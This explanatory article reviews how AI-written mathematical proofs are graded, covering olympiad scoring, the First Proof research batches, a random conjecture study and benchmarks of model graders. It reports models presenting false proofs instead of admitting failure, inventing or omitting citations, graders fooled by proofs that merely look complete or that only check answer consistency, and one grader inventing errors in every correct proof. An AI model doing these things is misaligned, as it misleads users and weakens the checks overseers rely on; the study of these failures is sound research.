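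The prompt told models that admitting uncertainty was much better than making a false claim. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions admitted that they had not solved the problem, and o3, one of the six models tested, wrote 109 of those. However, among the three models compared on whether their correct answers came with valid proofs, o3 had the lowest rate.

### Where judges disagree

Two judges graded about a tenth of the corpus and agreed on 90.4% of those proofs. Judges marked fewer than 3% of the whole corpus as uncertain, so in many of the disagreements one judge must have been wrong without feeling unsure. The study's coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because one judge had overlooked an error, which clearer instructions couldn't have prevented.

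Dekoninck and colleagues estimate how often a judge is wrong by assuming that two judges make mistakes independently, each with probability $p$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$(1-p)^2+p^2=0.904,$$

which gives a $p$ of about 5%.

This calculation treats false acceptances and false rejections alike, but overlooked errors lead only to false acceptances. Suppose that the judges' only mistakes were false acceptances. Let $w$ be the proportion of proofs that are wrong and $q$ the chance that a judge overlooks the error. Judges rejected 57% of the proofs, so $w(1-q)=0.57$. They disagreed on 9.6%, so $2wq(1-q)=0.096$. Dividing the second equation by the first gives $2q\approx 0.168$, so $q$ is about 8% and $w$ about 62%. A judge would then pass about one wrong proof in twelve, and about one in eight of the proofs marked correct would be wrong. The real figure could be higher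 still, because both calculations assume that the judges' mistakes are independent, and an error that is hard for one judge to spot is probably hard for the other too.

Partway through the project, Dekoninck and colleagues started giving judges a summary of each proof, written by o4-mini, that listed up to four possible faults but gave no verdict. The judges said the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. To check whether the summaries also biased the judges, the researchers compared how often they agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts before and after the change, and found no significant difference. This suggests there was no large bias, but it can't rule out a small one. Nobody directly measured whether the judges had become more accurate.

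A marking scheme lists the steps a judge should look for, but it can't stop the judge from overlooking an error. It helps more once both judges have seen the fault and disagree about how many points to deduct. This depends on careful wording. For the 2026 USAMO, the MathArena team used a model to draft the schemes, then had to rewrite most of them because some were so rigid that they excluded small variations on valid approaches. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, the team had underestimated how much the wording mattered. Small problems of phrasing often misled the model graders and were a major reason their scores differed from the human graders' scores. People have similar trouble. In 2024, Chen spent several meetings mostly explaining two items of the snail scheme to team leaders.

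Publishing the scheme lets outsiders check the grading. Someone who thinks a proof shouldn't lose a point in problem 1 for a missing digit count can add the point back and see whether any conclusion changes. Petrov and colleagues published their schemes along with the judges' reasons for each score, so a reader can tell whether a low score comes from a serious error or a strict rule. The IMO keeps its schemes confidential, which makes its scores hard for outsiders to check.

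This mattered in July 2025, when AI companies wanted quick confirmation of their IMO results. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives carrying laptops around the closing party and asking coordinators to evaluate solutions on the spot. These coordinators did not discuss the solutions with team leaders or the problem's other coordinators, so their opinions were not IMO scores. *IMO 2025*, a blog post from the same month, calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best". The solutions may well have been right. Google and OpenAI published theirs, and a commenter who read the answers to three of the problems expected them all to get the full 7 points.

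### Perfect marks

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported 35 points out of 42 at the 2025 IMO. In 2026, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (the company behind the RedNote app) announced perfect scores, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. According to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), the companies received the problems after the students had taken the exam, had to submit within a time limit, and sent their solutions to the IMO organisers for grading. An investor reported perfect scores for four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. But Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out that agents based on Claude graded those four models' solutions, and model graders can be generous.

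USAMO scores rose just as fast, and GPT-5.5 reached 98% on the 2026 contest. Three model graders scored each solution, and people then reviewed them all. Many solutions to the two geometry problems ran to pages of algebra, so the reviewers assumed that the model graders had together found every error, and concentrated on penalising those errors consistently. If all three model graders had missed an error there, the reviewers would probably have missed it too. At university level, the official graders of the 2025 Putnam gave a DeepSeek system 86%, which would have put it among the top three human contestants. They knew that an AI system had written the solutions, but not which one.

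For the best models, the gap between answers and proofs has closed on school competitions. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both the AIME and HMMT, a final-answer tournament run by Harvard and MIT students, and about the same on the USAMO. Other models still show a gap. On MathArena's final-answer tests, GPT-5.4 scored 82.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3%, a difference of only four points. On the USAMO, GPT-5.4 scored twice as high as Claude Opus 4.6, so the final-answer scores were of little use for choosing a model to write proofs.

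Competition grading is no longer much use for ranking the strongest models. A contest of six problems is also too small for that, since failing one problem lowers a score by 17 percentage points, and the MathArena team uses its proof contests only to track overall progress. Grading is still useful for checking how well smaller and cheaper models write proofs, and how readable the proofs are. The judges of the 2026 USAMO consistently found GPT-5.4's proofs the easiest to follow. They thought Qwen3.5-397B's proofs were often too short and left out important details, and that the long paragraphs of GLM 5, another open model, made its arguments hard to find.

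Perfect competition scores are weaker evidence about a model's ability to do research. Contests seldom test whether a model will reject a false statement, and GPT-5.4 did badly on BrokenArXiv, which does test this, despite its high USAMO score. Competition graders also know at least one solution before they read any attempts, which lets them write a marking scheme.

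## Refereeing AI proofs of research problems

The referee of a research proof usually has no marking scheme and no other solution to compare it with. Because one fatal flaw is enough to reject a proof, referees tend to begin with quick tests that a wrong proof is likely to fail, and read the whole proof carefully only if it passes them.

### Tests that can sink a proof

Referees benefit from knowing in advance where the main difficulty of a problem lies. Larry Guth's problem about maps between four-dimensional boxes has an easier version, in which the map can be defined on only part of the first box. In a statement that Abouzaid and colleagues published with the problem, Guth says that the main novelty of the human proof is a new way to distinguish the two problems. A referee who knows this can look for the place where a submission uses the whole box. If there isn't one, the submission probably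 misses the main difficulty, even if the rest of it is good.

Lemmas are worth trying on small or extreme cases before anyone reads their proofs. Take problem 3 of the same batch, in which some weights add up to 1 and each counts with probability $p$. The question is when the total is at least $p$ with probability at least $p$. Suppose there are three weights of 1/3. If $p$ is exactly 1/3, one weight is enough, and the probability that at least one counts is $1-(2/3)^3=19/27$, well above 1/3. If $p$ is a hair larger, two weights have to count, and the probability drops to about 7/27, which is too small. For any $p$ between 1/3 and 1/2, the probability that at least two count is $3p^2-2p^3$, and

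$$p-(3p^2-2p^3)=p(1-p)(1-2p)>0,$$

so the inequality fails on that whole range. Two weights of 1/2 rule out everything between 1/2 and 1, because both have to count and $p^2<p$. These two cases leave only the values up to 1/3, together with 1/2 and 1. A referee can therefore throw out any lemma that would imply the inequality at, say, $p=0.4$. A single weight of 1 is useful too, because the total then reaches $p$ with probability exactly $p$, which refutes any lemma promising strictly more.

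Checking how a claim behaves under scaling is even quicker. In Guth's theorem, let $S_1$ to $S_4$ be the sides of the second box, from shortest to longest. The conclusion is that, for some constant $k$, at least one of two things is true. Either the product of the first box's two longest sides is more than $k$ times the same product for the second box, or the first box's volume is more than

$$k\,S_1S_4\sqrt{S_2S_3^3}.$$

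Doubling every length in both boxes doesn't change how much the map stretches areas, so it shouldn't change whether the conclusion holds. The two comparisons pass this test because both sides of the first grow by a factor of 4 and both sides of the second by a factor of 16 (4 from the square root and 2 each from $S_1$ and $S_4$). Momus's inequalities on the same problem failed it. Passing proves little, though, because many other formulas would pass too, including $k$ times the plain volume of the second box.

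The test that Srivastava and Weinberger used in February, asking whether an argument proves too much, also works on famous problems. Suppose a referee receives a short proof that no two positive whole-number cubes add up to a cube, and the proof never uses the fact that the numbers are whole. Then it would also rule out 1, 1 and the cube root of 2, whose cubes satisfy 1 + 1 = 2. So the proof has to be wrong, and the referee can say so without finding the mistake.

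Checking the citations takes longer, because the referee has to compare the hypotheses as well as the conclusions. In its solution to problem 2, for example, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro credited Michael Sadowsky with a smooth way of placing a flat Möbius band in space. Sadowsky's surface has slopes that vary continuously, but it isn't smooth, and Halpern and Weaver found the first smooth one in 1977. The referees treated the wrong name as easy to fix because the theorem that the proof needed does exist, but an invented theorem would be a more serious error.

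These tests can only reject a proof. To accept one, somebody has to read it through, and if Pixton is right that every line of an AI proof is suspect, this takes more work than reading a human proof. Suppose a proof has 200 steps and one error, and the referee studies the twenty hardest steps and skims the rest. If 90% of errors fall among the hardest steps, the referee finds the error 90% of the time. If the error is equally likely to be anywhere, the referee finds it only 10% of the time, and would have to study 180 steps to get back to 90%.

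The June reports only partly support Pixton. Referees rejected four of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solutions, and the fatal error in each was at the hardest step, where a referee of human work would look first. Momus, however, made elementary mistakes in odd places. The problem Pixton describes matters most for proofs with no error at the hardest step, and referees did complain about such proofs. One rated the UCLA system's solution to problem 6 essentially flawless, but warned that its technical arguments were so tangled together and so poorly motivated that they were hard to check line by line.

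### The February trial

In February 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues posted the first batch of First Proof, ten questions from their own research. Each question had an unpublished proof of about five pages or less, which they kept encrypted until 13 February while anyone could try the questions. The organisers said that the list should not be considered a benchmark, partly because ten questions were too few and partly because they had no formal grading scheme. A question can have several correct proofs or counterexamples, so an expert has to judge each answer individually. One question asked the solver to "state and prove" a characterization, so the grader also has to decide whether the chosen statement is a good one.

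Mathematicians discussed the answers on a message board. According to the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences, language models collectively solved at least six of the ten, but some solutions were nearly impossible to vet. In some cases it was also hard to tell how much of the work the AI had done and how much came from the mathematicians coaxing it.

OpenAI's entry shows both difficulties. The company published attempts at all ten problems, including the one at problem 2 that it had initially thought was probably correct. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after experts commented, the company revised its count to at least five likely correct. Specialists were still reviewing several others. In *First Proof submissions*, OpenAI acknowledges that for some problems it presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgment, and that its process did not meet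 the standard of a controlled evaluation. Such selection can raise the success rate considerably. If a model solves a problem on 30% of its attempts and an expert can always pick out a correct one, four attempts produce a solution 76% of the time, while a user without the expert would still get a correct answer only 30% of the time.

### Thirty referees and thirty-nine proofs

The organisers did all the testing for the second batch themselves. Nature called it the first test to combine research-level questions, problems that don't appear in the training data, and formal grading by mathematicians.

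Contributors supplied problems that they had solved but never made public, with proofs of at most eight pages. They promised not to discuss the problems with an AI system unless its provider kept no data. Each contributor wrote down in advance what was new about the proof, how it worked and how hard it had been. One outside expert refereed each human solution. In April the contributors tested several models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, on the candidate problems, with a limit of thirty minutes. Abouzaid and colleagues dropped two problems that turned out to follow from published results, and the models solved none of the ten that remained. So the ten were somewhat harder for AI than a typical lemma from a research paper.

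The organisers tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own, along with three harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times, split up the work and check the results. ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) and the UCLA system relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and Momus (Princeton) relied mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Errors in OpenAI's service left ProofCouncil without an answer to Problem 6, so the four systems produced 39 answers in total.

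Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. The editors replaced the systems' names with those of animals, such as Ocelot and Badger, and gave each solution to two or three referees depending on how intricate it looked. The referees could ask one another mathematical questions but had to reach their own judgments. They chose among four verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
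|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any remaining disagreement is about style |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that the writer can readily correct |
| Major revisions | A flaw in carrying out the strategy that would take significant work to repair |
| Reject | The strategy isn't clearly salvageable |

The first two count as a pass, so the line between minor and major revisions decides whether a system has solved the problem. Some referees asked where that line was, and the editors told them to imagine that a mathematician in the field had repaired the error. If they were confident enough not to check the repair, the revision was minor. The test reflects the difference between a gap in a routine calculation and a gap at the crux, and unlike a points scheme, it doesn't require anyone to foresee the error. However, it depends on how confident a particular referee is about an imaginary colleague's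 work. The editors also ruled that a comprehensible, correct solution couldn't fall below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

On seven of the ten problems, at least one system passed. On two more, the best verdict was major revisions. The editors' decisions add up to 17 passes, 3 major revisions and 19 rejections.

| System | Passes | Major revisions | Rejections | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
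| ProofCouncil | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 1 | 0 | 9 | about $1,014 |

How long people had taken to solve a problem was a poor guide to whether AI could solve it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had spent four or five months on problem 6, and two of the three systems that answered it produced essentially flawless proofs. No system passed problem 4, on which Guth had spent a third of the working day for about two weeks, or problem 10, which its contributor thought should take a strong graduate student in the subfield two or three weeks. The organisers thought that the systems did best when a problem resembled something already in the literature.

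The seven also include problem 3, which nobody has fully solved. Its contributors proved the inequality only for $p$ up to $10^{-46}$, and said that extending this to 1/3 might be about as hard as proving a conjecture open for almost forty years. ProofCouncil proved it for $p=1/k$ for every positive whole number $k$, and for $p=2/k$ when $k$ is at least 6. The referees judged this second family new and passed the solution. That seems fair, since ProofCouncil's partial answer covers values that the contributors' proof doesn't, but the problem counts as solved in a weaker sense than the other six.

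### Passing without being publishable

A proof could pass in June if its mathematics was right or nearly right, even if a journal would have rejected the paper. Richard Schwartz, who had recently proved a famous conjecture about paper Möbius bands, based Problem 2 on it but changed the setting so that his published theorem didn't apply directly. Three systems passed by translating his proof into the new setting, which he had named in advance as one of the two ways to succeed. Two of them reused his paper's labels for the corners and edges of its diagrams without citing it, and the third cited it only as background for a different part. One reviewer, evidently Schwartz, called the omission "pretty shocking". Abouzaid and colleagues say they would have flagged a person's work for plagiarism in the same circumstances.

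The referees found missing, wrong or invented references in nine of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten solutions. On problem 1, the solutions from ChatGPT and UCLA followed a technique from a paper by Daniel Turetsky whose title contains some of the problem's key words, but neither mentioned the paper.

Attribution can be judged separately from correctness when the question is whether a theorem holds, but it affects how easily a referee can check the proof. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 9 listed the right references at the end but never cited them in the text, where it called some recent results "standard". The referees said that this made the proof harder to check. Without a citation at the relevant step, they had to prove the claim themselves or search for a source.

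### What it costs to write and to check

Extra computing can improve results, but not reliably. The UCLA harness cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the model inside it, and passed on the same five problems. ProofCouncil cost 27 times as much as ChatGPT and passed on problems 3 and 5, where every other system failed. Its solution to problem 5 even established a stronger intermediate result than the human proof did.

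None of these figures includes the referees' work. They wrote at least two reports on each solution, or at least 78 in total, and an expert had already vetted each human proof. Some of the solutions that nearly worked took the most effort. For example, the referees of ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8 tried to fill its gap and had some ideas, but didn't find a proof. One referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to rewrite ProofCouncil's solution to problem 10, which followed a correct approach but was hardly understandable outside a small circle. ChatGPT's solutions cost about $12 each to produce, far less than a day of an expert's time.

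The writing made the referees' work harder, apart from any errors. No solution to problem 2 included a figure, although mathematicians in that subject need diagrams to follow a construction. ChatGPT's solution to problem 7 was correct, but it identified its method for computing the shape's holes only by one word near the end. UCLA's solution to problem 1 proved statements that no mathematician would bother to prove, and was sometimes so pedantic that the referees lost track of the argument.

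### The third batch

In October 2026, First Proof tested five systems on ten new problems with human proofs of up to twelve pages. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the systems and the models they used, and describes the refereeing. About thirty referees, again not knowing which system had written which proof, scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a system can now get full marks for its mathematics even if its writing is poor.

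The scale for correctness ran from −1 to 1, with 0 for a blank or an admitted partial result. A system could therefore lose as much for a wrong answer as it gained for a right one. The organisers averaged the referees' scores and counted a problem as correct if the average was at least 0.5, as Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, explain in a comparison with their own system.

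| System | Models used | Problems correct |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and four others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Itself | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

Siege declined five of the ten problems and scored zero on each. Three of its five answers were correct, a slightly lower proportion than for GPT-6 Astra, which answered everything. A system that declines the problems it would have got wrong should be more reliable on the rest. Siege wasn't, although five answers are too few to say much. By declining the other five, Siege did avoid the penalty for any it would have got wrong.

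MerLean, a harness that used GPT-6 Astra along with another model, solved three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra alone, which suggests that a harness can make results worse. ProofCouncil had become both better and cheaper, but its run on the ten problems still cost $1,888, about fifty times the $36 that GPT-6 Astra's run cost. Because of this gap, First Proof raises the concern that access to computing could become a barrier to basic research in mathematics.

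The open-weight batch gave the clearest result of the three. Anybody can download and run an open-weight model, so a mathematics department could use one to check its own papers without paying a company for each query. Humanize's solutions cost about $2,000 in total, and all of them contained major errors. The reviewers thought it was generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

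Writing remained the weak point of the best systems. Nine of ProofCouncil's ten answers were mathematically correct, but a third got a negative average score for exposition. Seven of the ten had adequate citations, compared with four of ten for GPT-6 Astra alone, so the harness seems to have helped with citations.

### How far ten problems go

The three batches contain thirty problems, of which the organisers graded only twenty. If the problems in a batch were a random sample, seven correct out of ten would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. ProofCouncil's lead over GPT-6 Astra in October comes from four problems, three that only ProofCouncil got right and one that only GPT-6 Astra got right. If the two systems were equally good, ProofCouncil would do at least that well about 31% of the time. A gap of nine to zero, however, is very unlikely to be luck.

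Scores from different batches are risky to compare. First Proof says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in October than in June. For ProofCouncil, that is true only if its June total was seven. The editors recorded six passes, and the seventh is presumably problem 6, where the service failure left it with nothing to submit. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* avoided the same difficulty by saying that the best model had solved six or seven. The October batch also had different problems, with longer human proofs, and a different rule for what counted as correct. Improvement is still the most likely explanation, since the models were newer, but the two extra problems are not a reliable measure of it.

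The referees also disagreed with each other. In June, one reviewer asked for minor revisions to ProofCouncil's solution to problem 1, and the other found it essentially flawless. One of the three referees of ChatGPT's solution to problem 10 placed it between major revisions and rejection. The referees of ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8 were split between the same two verdicts. Most of this disagreement didn't affect the totals, since the editors mention no solution in their summaries that one referee passed and another rejected. In October, GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.67 on a problem about geodesic boundaries, which is above the threshold, but at least one referee must have given it less than full marks.

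Two features of the design probably made the referees' work easier than refereeing for a journal. The problems had known answers, so when a system tried to prove the opposite, as Momus did twice in June, the referees could tell it was wrong without reading the argument. The contributors had also suggested the referees, who were therefore close to the subject. A journal editor who receives a surprising new theorem has to find such people, and they must check the proof without knowing whether the theorem is true.

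First Proof has received unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose systems it has tested. The organisers say that none of this money paid the editors or the board, and the contributors to the second batch agreed to do no work for AI companies while that batch ran.

### Two hundred conjectures chosen at random

Famous successes give a distorted picture of what models can do, because companies and mathematicians announce the problems that AI solved and seldom list the ones it didn't. First Proof avoids this by fixing its problems in advance, but people still choose them. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) instead collected conjectures from recent mathematics preprints, used language models to remove those that were already settled or merely background, and drew 200 of the remaining papers at random. They took one conjecture from each paper so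 that an author with a long list wouldn't dominate the sample.

They gave each conjecture to GPT-5.6 Sol, along with the whole paper and permission to search the web. They told it that leaving a conjecture unresolved was acceptable and that a claimed proof with a gap was "far worse than an honest UNRESOLVED". In June, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had received nearly the opposite instruction, which was not to return without a complete proof. Unresolved conjectures went to a stronger model, which also received the earlier attempt, and then to a third model.

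| Pass | Model | Conjectures tried | Counterexamples proposed | Proofs proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 |

The models proposed answers to 125 of the 200 conjectures. Jenne and colleagues gave each proof or counterexample, with the source paper, to a new instance of the model that had written it and asked whether it was correct. The reviewing instances accepted about 84%, including all 17 from the third pass. The researchers then looked through these reviews for obvious problems. No specialist checked the mathematics, and the researchers warn against reading the numbers as rates of newly solved problems.

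The 84% is hard to interpret because nobody measured how often the reviewer overlooks an error. Suppose it never rejects a correct answer. If it catches every wrong one, then 16% of the answers were wrong. If it catches only half, then 32% were wrong, and about one in five of those that passed are still wrong. A model reviewing work like its own may well share the misunderstanding that caused the error, so the perfect record of the third pass could mean that GPT-6 Astra Pro writes better proofs or that it is too easily convinced by them.

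Some counterexamples were technically correct but used objects that the conjecture's authors had probably meant to exclude, such as the trivial group or a graph with a single vertex. One model labelled its own example a "literal counterexample". Others violated a hypothesis that the authors had left out of the conjecture's statement but perhaps given elsewhere in the paper. A referee who checked the examples only against the conjecture's wording would accept all of these. By the reviewing models' assessment, about 60% of the surviving counterexamples from the first two passes were ones that a specialist would have on a standard list of things to try. On the third pass, five of the six involved a less obvious modification.

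Nine of the proofs were of conjectures that a later preprint had settled, though three of those nine still included an argument of their own. Others followed almost immediately from published results, and some looked original to Jenne and colleagues, who are not specialists in most of the fields involved.

The failed attempts may be the most useful part of the study for referees. A typical unresolved attempt stated and proved between five and eight lemmas or theorems, and Jenne and colleagues write that reading one gives the impression that a solution is close. But longer attempts with more proved statements were no more likely to lead to a solution on the next pass. One third-pass attempt reported that the central inequality of the previous attempt was false. Seven of the eleven proofs from the third pass built on earlier attempts, so partial work could be useful, but nothing about its appearance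 showed which partial work would help.

A typical attempt cost between about 40 cents and $1.70. First Proof needed three referees for each problem. At that rate, an expert audit of the 125 proposed answers would take 375 referees.

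## Language models as graders

Recruiting hundreds of referees each time a model works through a list of conjectures is impractical, so researchers often have another language model read the proofs first. Model graders also pick the best of several candidate proofs and supply the rewards used to train other models. Anyone who relies on a model grader needs to know both how often it accepts a wrong proof and what fraction of the proofs it accepts are correct. That fraction can be low even if the grader rarely accepts a wrong proof, because most of the proofs it reads may be wrong.

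### How a model grader reaches a verdict

The grader receives a prompt containing the problem, the proof and instructions for judging it. The prompt may also include a marking scheme and a reference solution, which is a proof known to be correct. The grader writes an analysis and ends with a verdict, which is either a label ("correct" or "incorrect") or a score from 0 to 7.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same grader can pass a proof once and fail it the next time. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that smaller open models were at most about 10% less accurate than frontier models on competition proofs, but up to about 25% less consistent from one judgment to the next. Developers therefore often run a grader several times and take the average, the median or the most common verdict. The Nemotron system used a stricter rule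 at the 2026 IMO, accepting a proof only if all 16 judgments accepted it.

Accepting a proof only when every grading run approves it lets through fewer wrong proofs but rejects more correct ones. If a grader accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones, and its runs are independent, then requiring three approvals from three runs lowers those rates to 73% and 0.1%.

### Agreement with expert scores

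*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) tests which inputs help a language model grade proofs. Three models each wrote a proof for 145 problems from six competitions, and three experts scored the 435 proofs from 0 to 7 using marking schemes written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. When two experts scored the same proof, their scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. OpenAI's o3 then graded the proofs with different amounts of help.

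| Help given to o3 | Average error (points) | Within one point of the experts | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | 49.5% | +0.92 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 65.3% | +0.48 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 72.8% | −0.38 |
| Both | 0.96 | 76.5% | −0.01 |

Their best grader, ProofGrader, gives o3 both kinds of help, runs it five times and takes the median. Its average error is 0.926 points. Single runs in the same experiment averaged 0.981, so repeating the grading helped only a little.

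Part of this agreement comes from the grader and the experts using the same list of points. When the researchers had Gemini write new grading schemes from the same instructions, a single run's average error rose from 0.96 to 1.16. The error also depends on the mix of proofs. ProofGrader's average error was only 0.43 on proofs by two small models, because about 70% of those proofs earned no points and such proofs are easier to grade.

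ProofGrader gave more than one point too many to 10.8% of the proofs and more than one point too few to 12.2%. It was off by more than a point on 28.9% of the proofs by o3, the model it runs on, compared with 23.3% and 16.9% for the other two models.

Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) got even worse results from an unaided grader in *RefGrader*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro solutions that MathArena's human judges had already scored, and its average error was 2.32 points, compared with 1.87 if every solution had been given the average score. Gemini's scores rose and fell with the judges', but it almost never gave less than 3, so even worthless solutions got nearly half marks.

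To fix this, they collected correct solutions from an online forum. The grader sorts these by approach and finds the group closest to the solution it is marking. It then breaks that approach into steps, divides the 7 points among them and marks the solution. Giving the grader only the reference solution barely reduced the error, from 2.32 to 2.27. Deriving a marking scheme from the reference solution reduced the error to 1.49, and two versions that distributed the points more carefully reached 1.33 and 1.26. Averaging repeated runs of the unaided grader gave no consistent gain, so the improvement did not come from extra computing.

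The unaided grader was quite good at separating complete solutions from incomplete ones but had trouble telling partial progress from none. A referee mostly needs the first ability. However, referees have no marking scheme or reference solution, and o3 was least accurate without them.

### The appearance of completeness

Ma and colleagues read 50 of the proofs that ProofGrader had badly misgraded and named the recurring failures. In one, which they called "appearance of completeness", a solution got a high score because its sections, lemmas and final condition matched the marking scheme, although its central claim was false. For example, o3 incorrectly rewrote a condition in a 2025 olympiad problem, and so claimed that a range of pairs $(a,b)$ always satisfied it.

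ProofGrader also treated fatal errors as missing detail. DeepSeek-R1 based an entire proof on the claim that a certain quantity is never negative. The claim has direct counterexamples, but ProofGrader still gave the proof partial credit. Gemini built an elaborate argument around a "height function" without checking that certain paths never cross, which the proof required. ProofGrader rewarded the overall structure and technical vocabulary. People make the same mistake when a proof intimidates them, although a language model isn't trying to avoid embarrassment.

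Giving the grader a reference solution and marking scheme helps it catch some proofs that look correct but aren't. On one Putnam problem, o3 without them described a proof as "essentially correct" and gave it 7 points. With them, it found that a key inequality fails and gave the same proof 1 point. Among the 20 proofs whose grades differed most with and without these materials, 80% were well presented but contained a fundamental logical error.

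ProofGrader made different mistakes on good proofs. It deducted points for false starts that a model had abandoned before writing a correct proof. It also deducted twice for a single flaw. In a valid geometry proof with one mislabelled point, it treated every later step as unjustified.

### Errors planted on purpose

Ma and colleagues could only use the errors that models happened to make. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, instead took correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO and planted errors that should lower the score by a particular number of points. Their benchmark, Trojan-Bench, has 48 human-made solutions. Of the 71 planted errors, 27 were logical gaps, 18 were misapplied theorems and only 8 were calculation mistakes.

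They measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 when two graders give identical scores and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. It penalises a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point disagreement. Two human experts reached 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even with the reference solution and marking scheme. Without them, the best model reached 0.53.

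With the marking scheme, voting by taking the most common of 16 scores improved agreement by only about 5% over a single run. GPT-4o's scores were on average 3.06 points too high whether it graded once, averaged 16 runs or used the most common score. Voting removes random variation but leaves any bias that all the runs share. The researchers had also set the models to vary their answers very little, so there was little random variation to remove.

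Marking schemes made some small models worse at grading. Qwen3-8B scored solutions about one point too high without a scheme and almost three points too high with one. Ospanov and colleagues think that small models treat the scheme as a checklist and award most of the points for each item when the text looks about right. This way of grading seems closely related to the appearance of completeness.

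Trojan-Bench covers only six problems, whose solutions had been public since 2025. It also did not test the strongest models of late 2026, so current graders may do better.

*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) audits a published metric, CoT-Pass@k, by automatically planting errors in correct solutions. The metric counts a question as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts reaches the right final answer and a model grader approves its reasoning. The grader is meant to exclude lucky guesses. The researchers took 720 correct solutions to exam and competition problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese and made four damaged copies of each. The table shows how often three graders approved each version. R1-distill is the grader the metric specifies.

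| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the reasoning | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | about 85% | about 92% | about 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer substituted throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the reasoning made no measurable difference. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 approved solutions more often when the wrong answer was substituted throughout than when only the last line was changed, even though substituting it throughout damages more of the reasoning. They seem to have mostly checked whether the reasoning and the final answer agreed. R1-distill approved most of the wrong answers either way.

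The edits were crude, and nobody checked whether each changed number affected later steps, so a sensible reader might excuse some of them as typos. But typos don't explain why graders accepted a wrong answer more readily when it appeared everywhere. None of the graders was a leading company's best model.

The result is more worrying for proofs than for problems with a final answer. A proof problem states the conclusion in advance, and almost every attempt, correct or not, ends with it. A grader that only checked whether the reasoning led up to the conclusion would probably reject few attempts.

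### Graders that reject too much

Language models often grade proofs too generously. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), the strongest models mostly scored between 60 and 65 out of 100 on a measure that combines accuracy on valid and invalid proofs, and their main weakness was accepting invalid ones. Other models are too strict. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 247 correct proofs in one test, inventing an error in each, while GPT-5.2 rejected 12%.

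A model can also be too strict when it has a marking scheme and a reference solution. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, compared OpenAI's o3-mini with teaching assistants as graders of 30 students' answers to a five-part proof problem at a US university. Graduate and undergraduate assistants chose the same quality category for a solution 87% of the time, while the model agreed with the graduate assistants 67% of the time. On the last part, which depended on the earlier ones, the two groups of assistants agreed 93% of the time, but the model agreed with either group only 33% of the time.

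The model often found real mistakes but judged them more harshly than the assistants did. It also deducted marks for omitting steps the course allowed students to skip, and sometimes for taking a different approach from the instructor's. A reference solution can therefore lead a grader to reject correct proofs. RefGrader's step of finding the closest known approach helps only if someone has already published a similar one.

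### What an acceptance is worth

Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones, and receives 1,000 proofs. If 500 are correct, it accepts 450 correct proofs and 50 wrong ones, so 90% of the proofs it accepts are correct. If 100 are correct, it accepts 90 correct proofs and 90 wrong ones, so 50% of the proofs it accepts are correct. If 10 are correct, it accepts 9 correct proofs and 99 wrong ones, so one in twelve of the proofs it accepts is correct.

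In general, if a proportion $p$ of the proofs is correct and the grader accepts correct proofs at rate $a$ and wrong ones at rate $b$, the proportion of its acceptances that are right is

$$\frac{ap}{ap+b(1-p)}.$$

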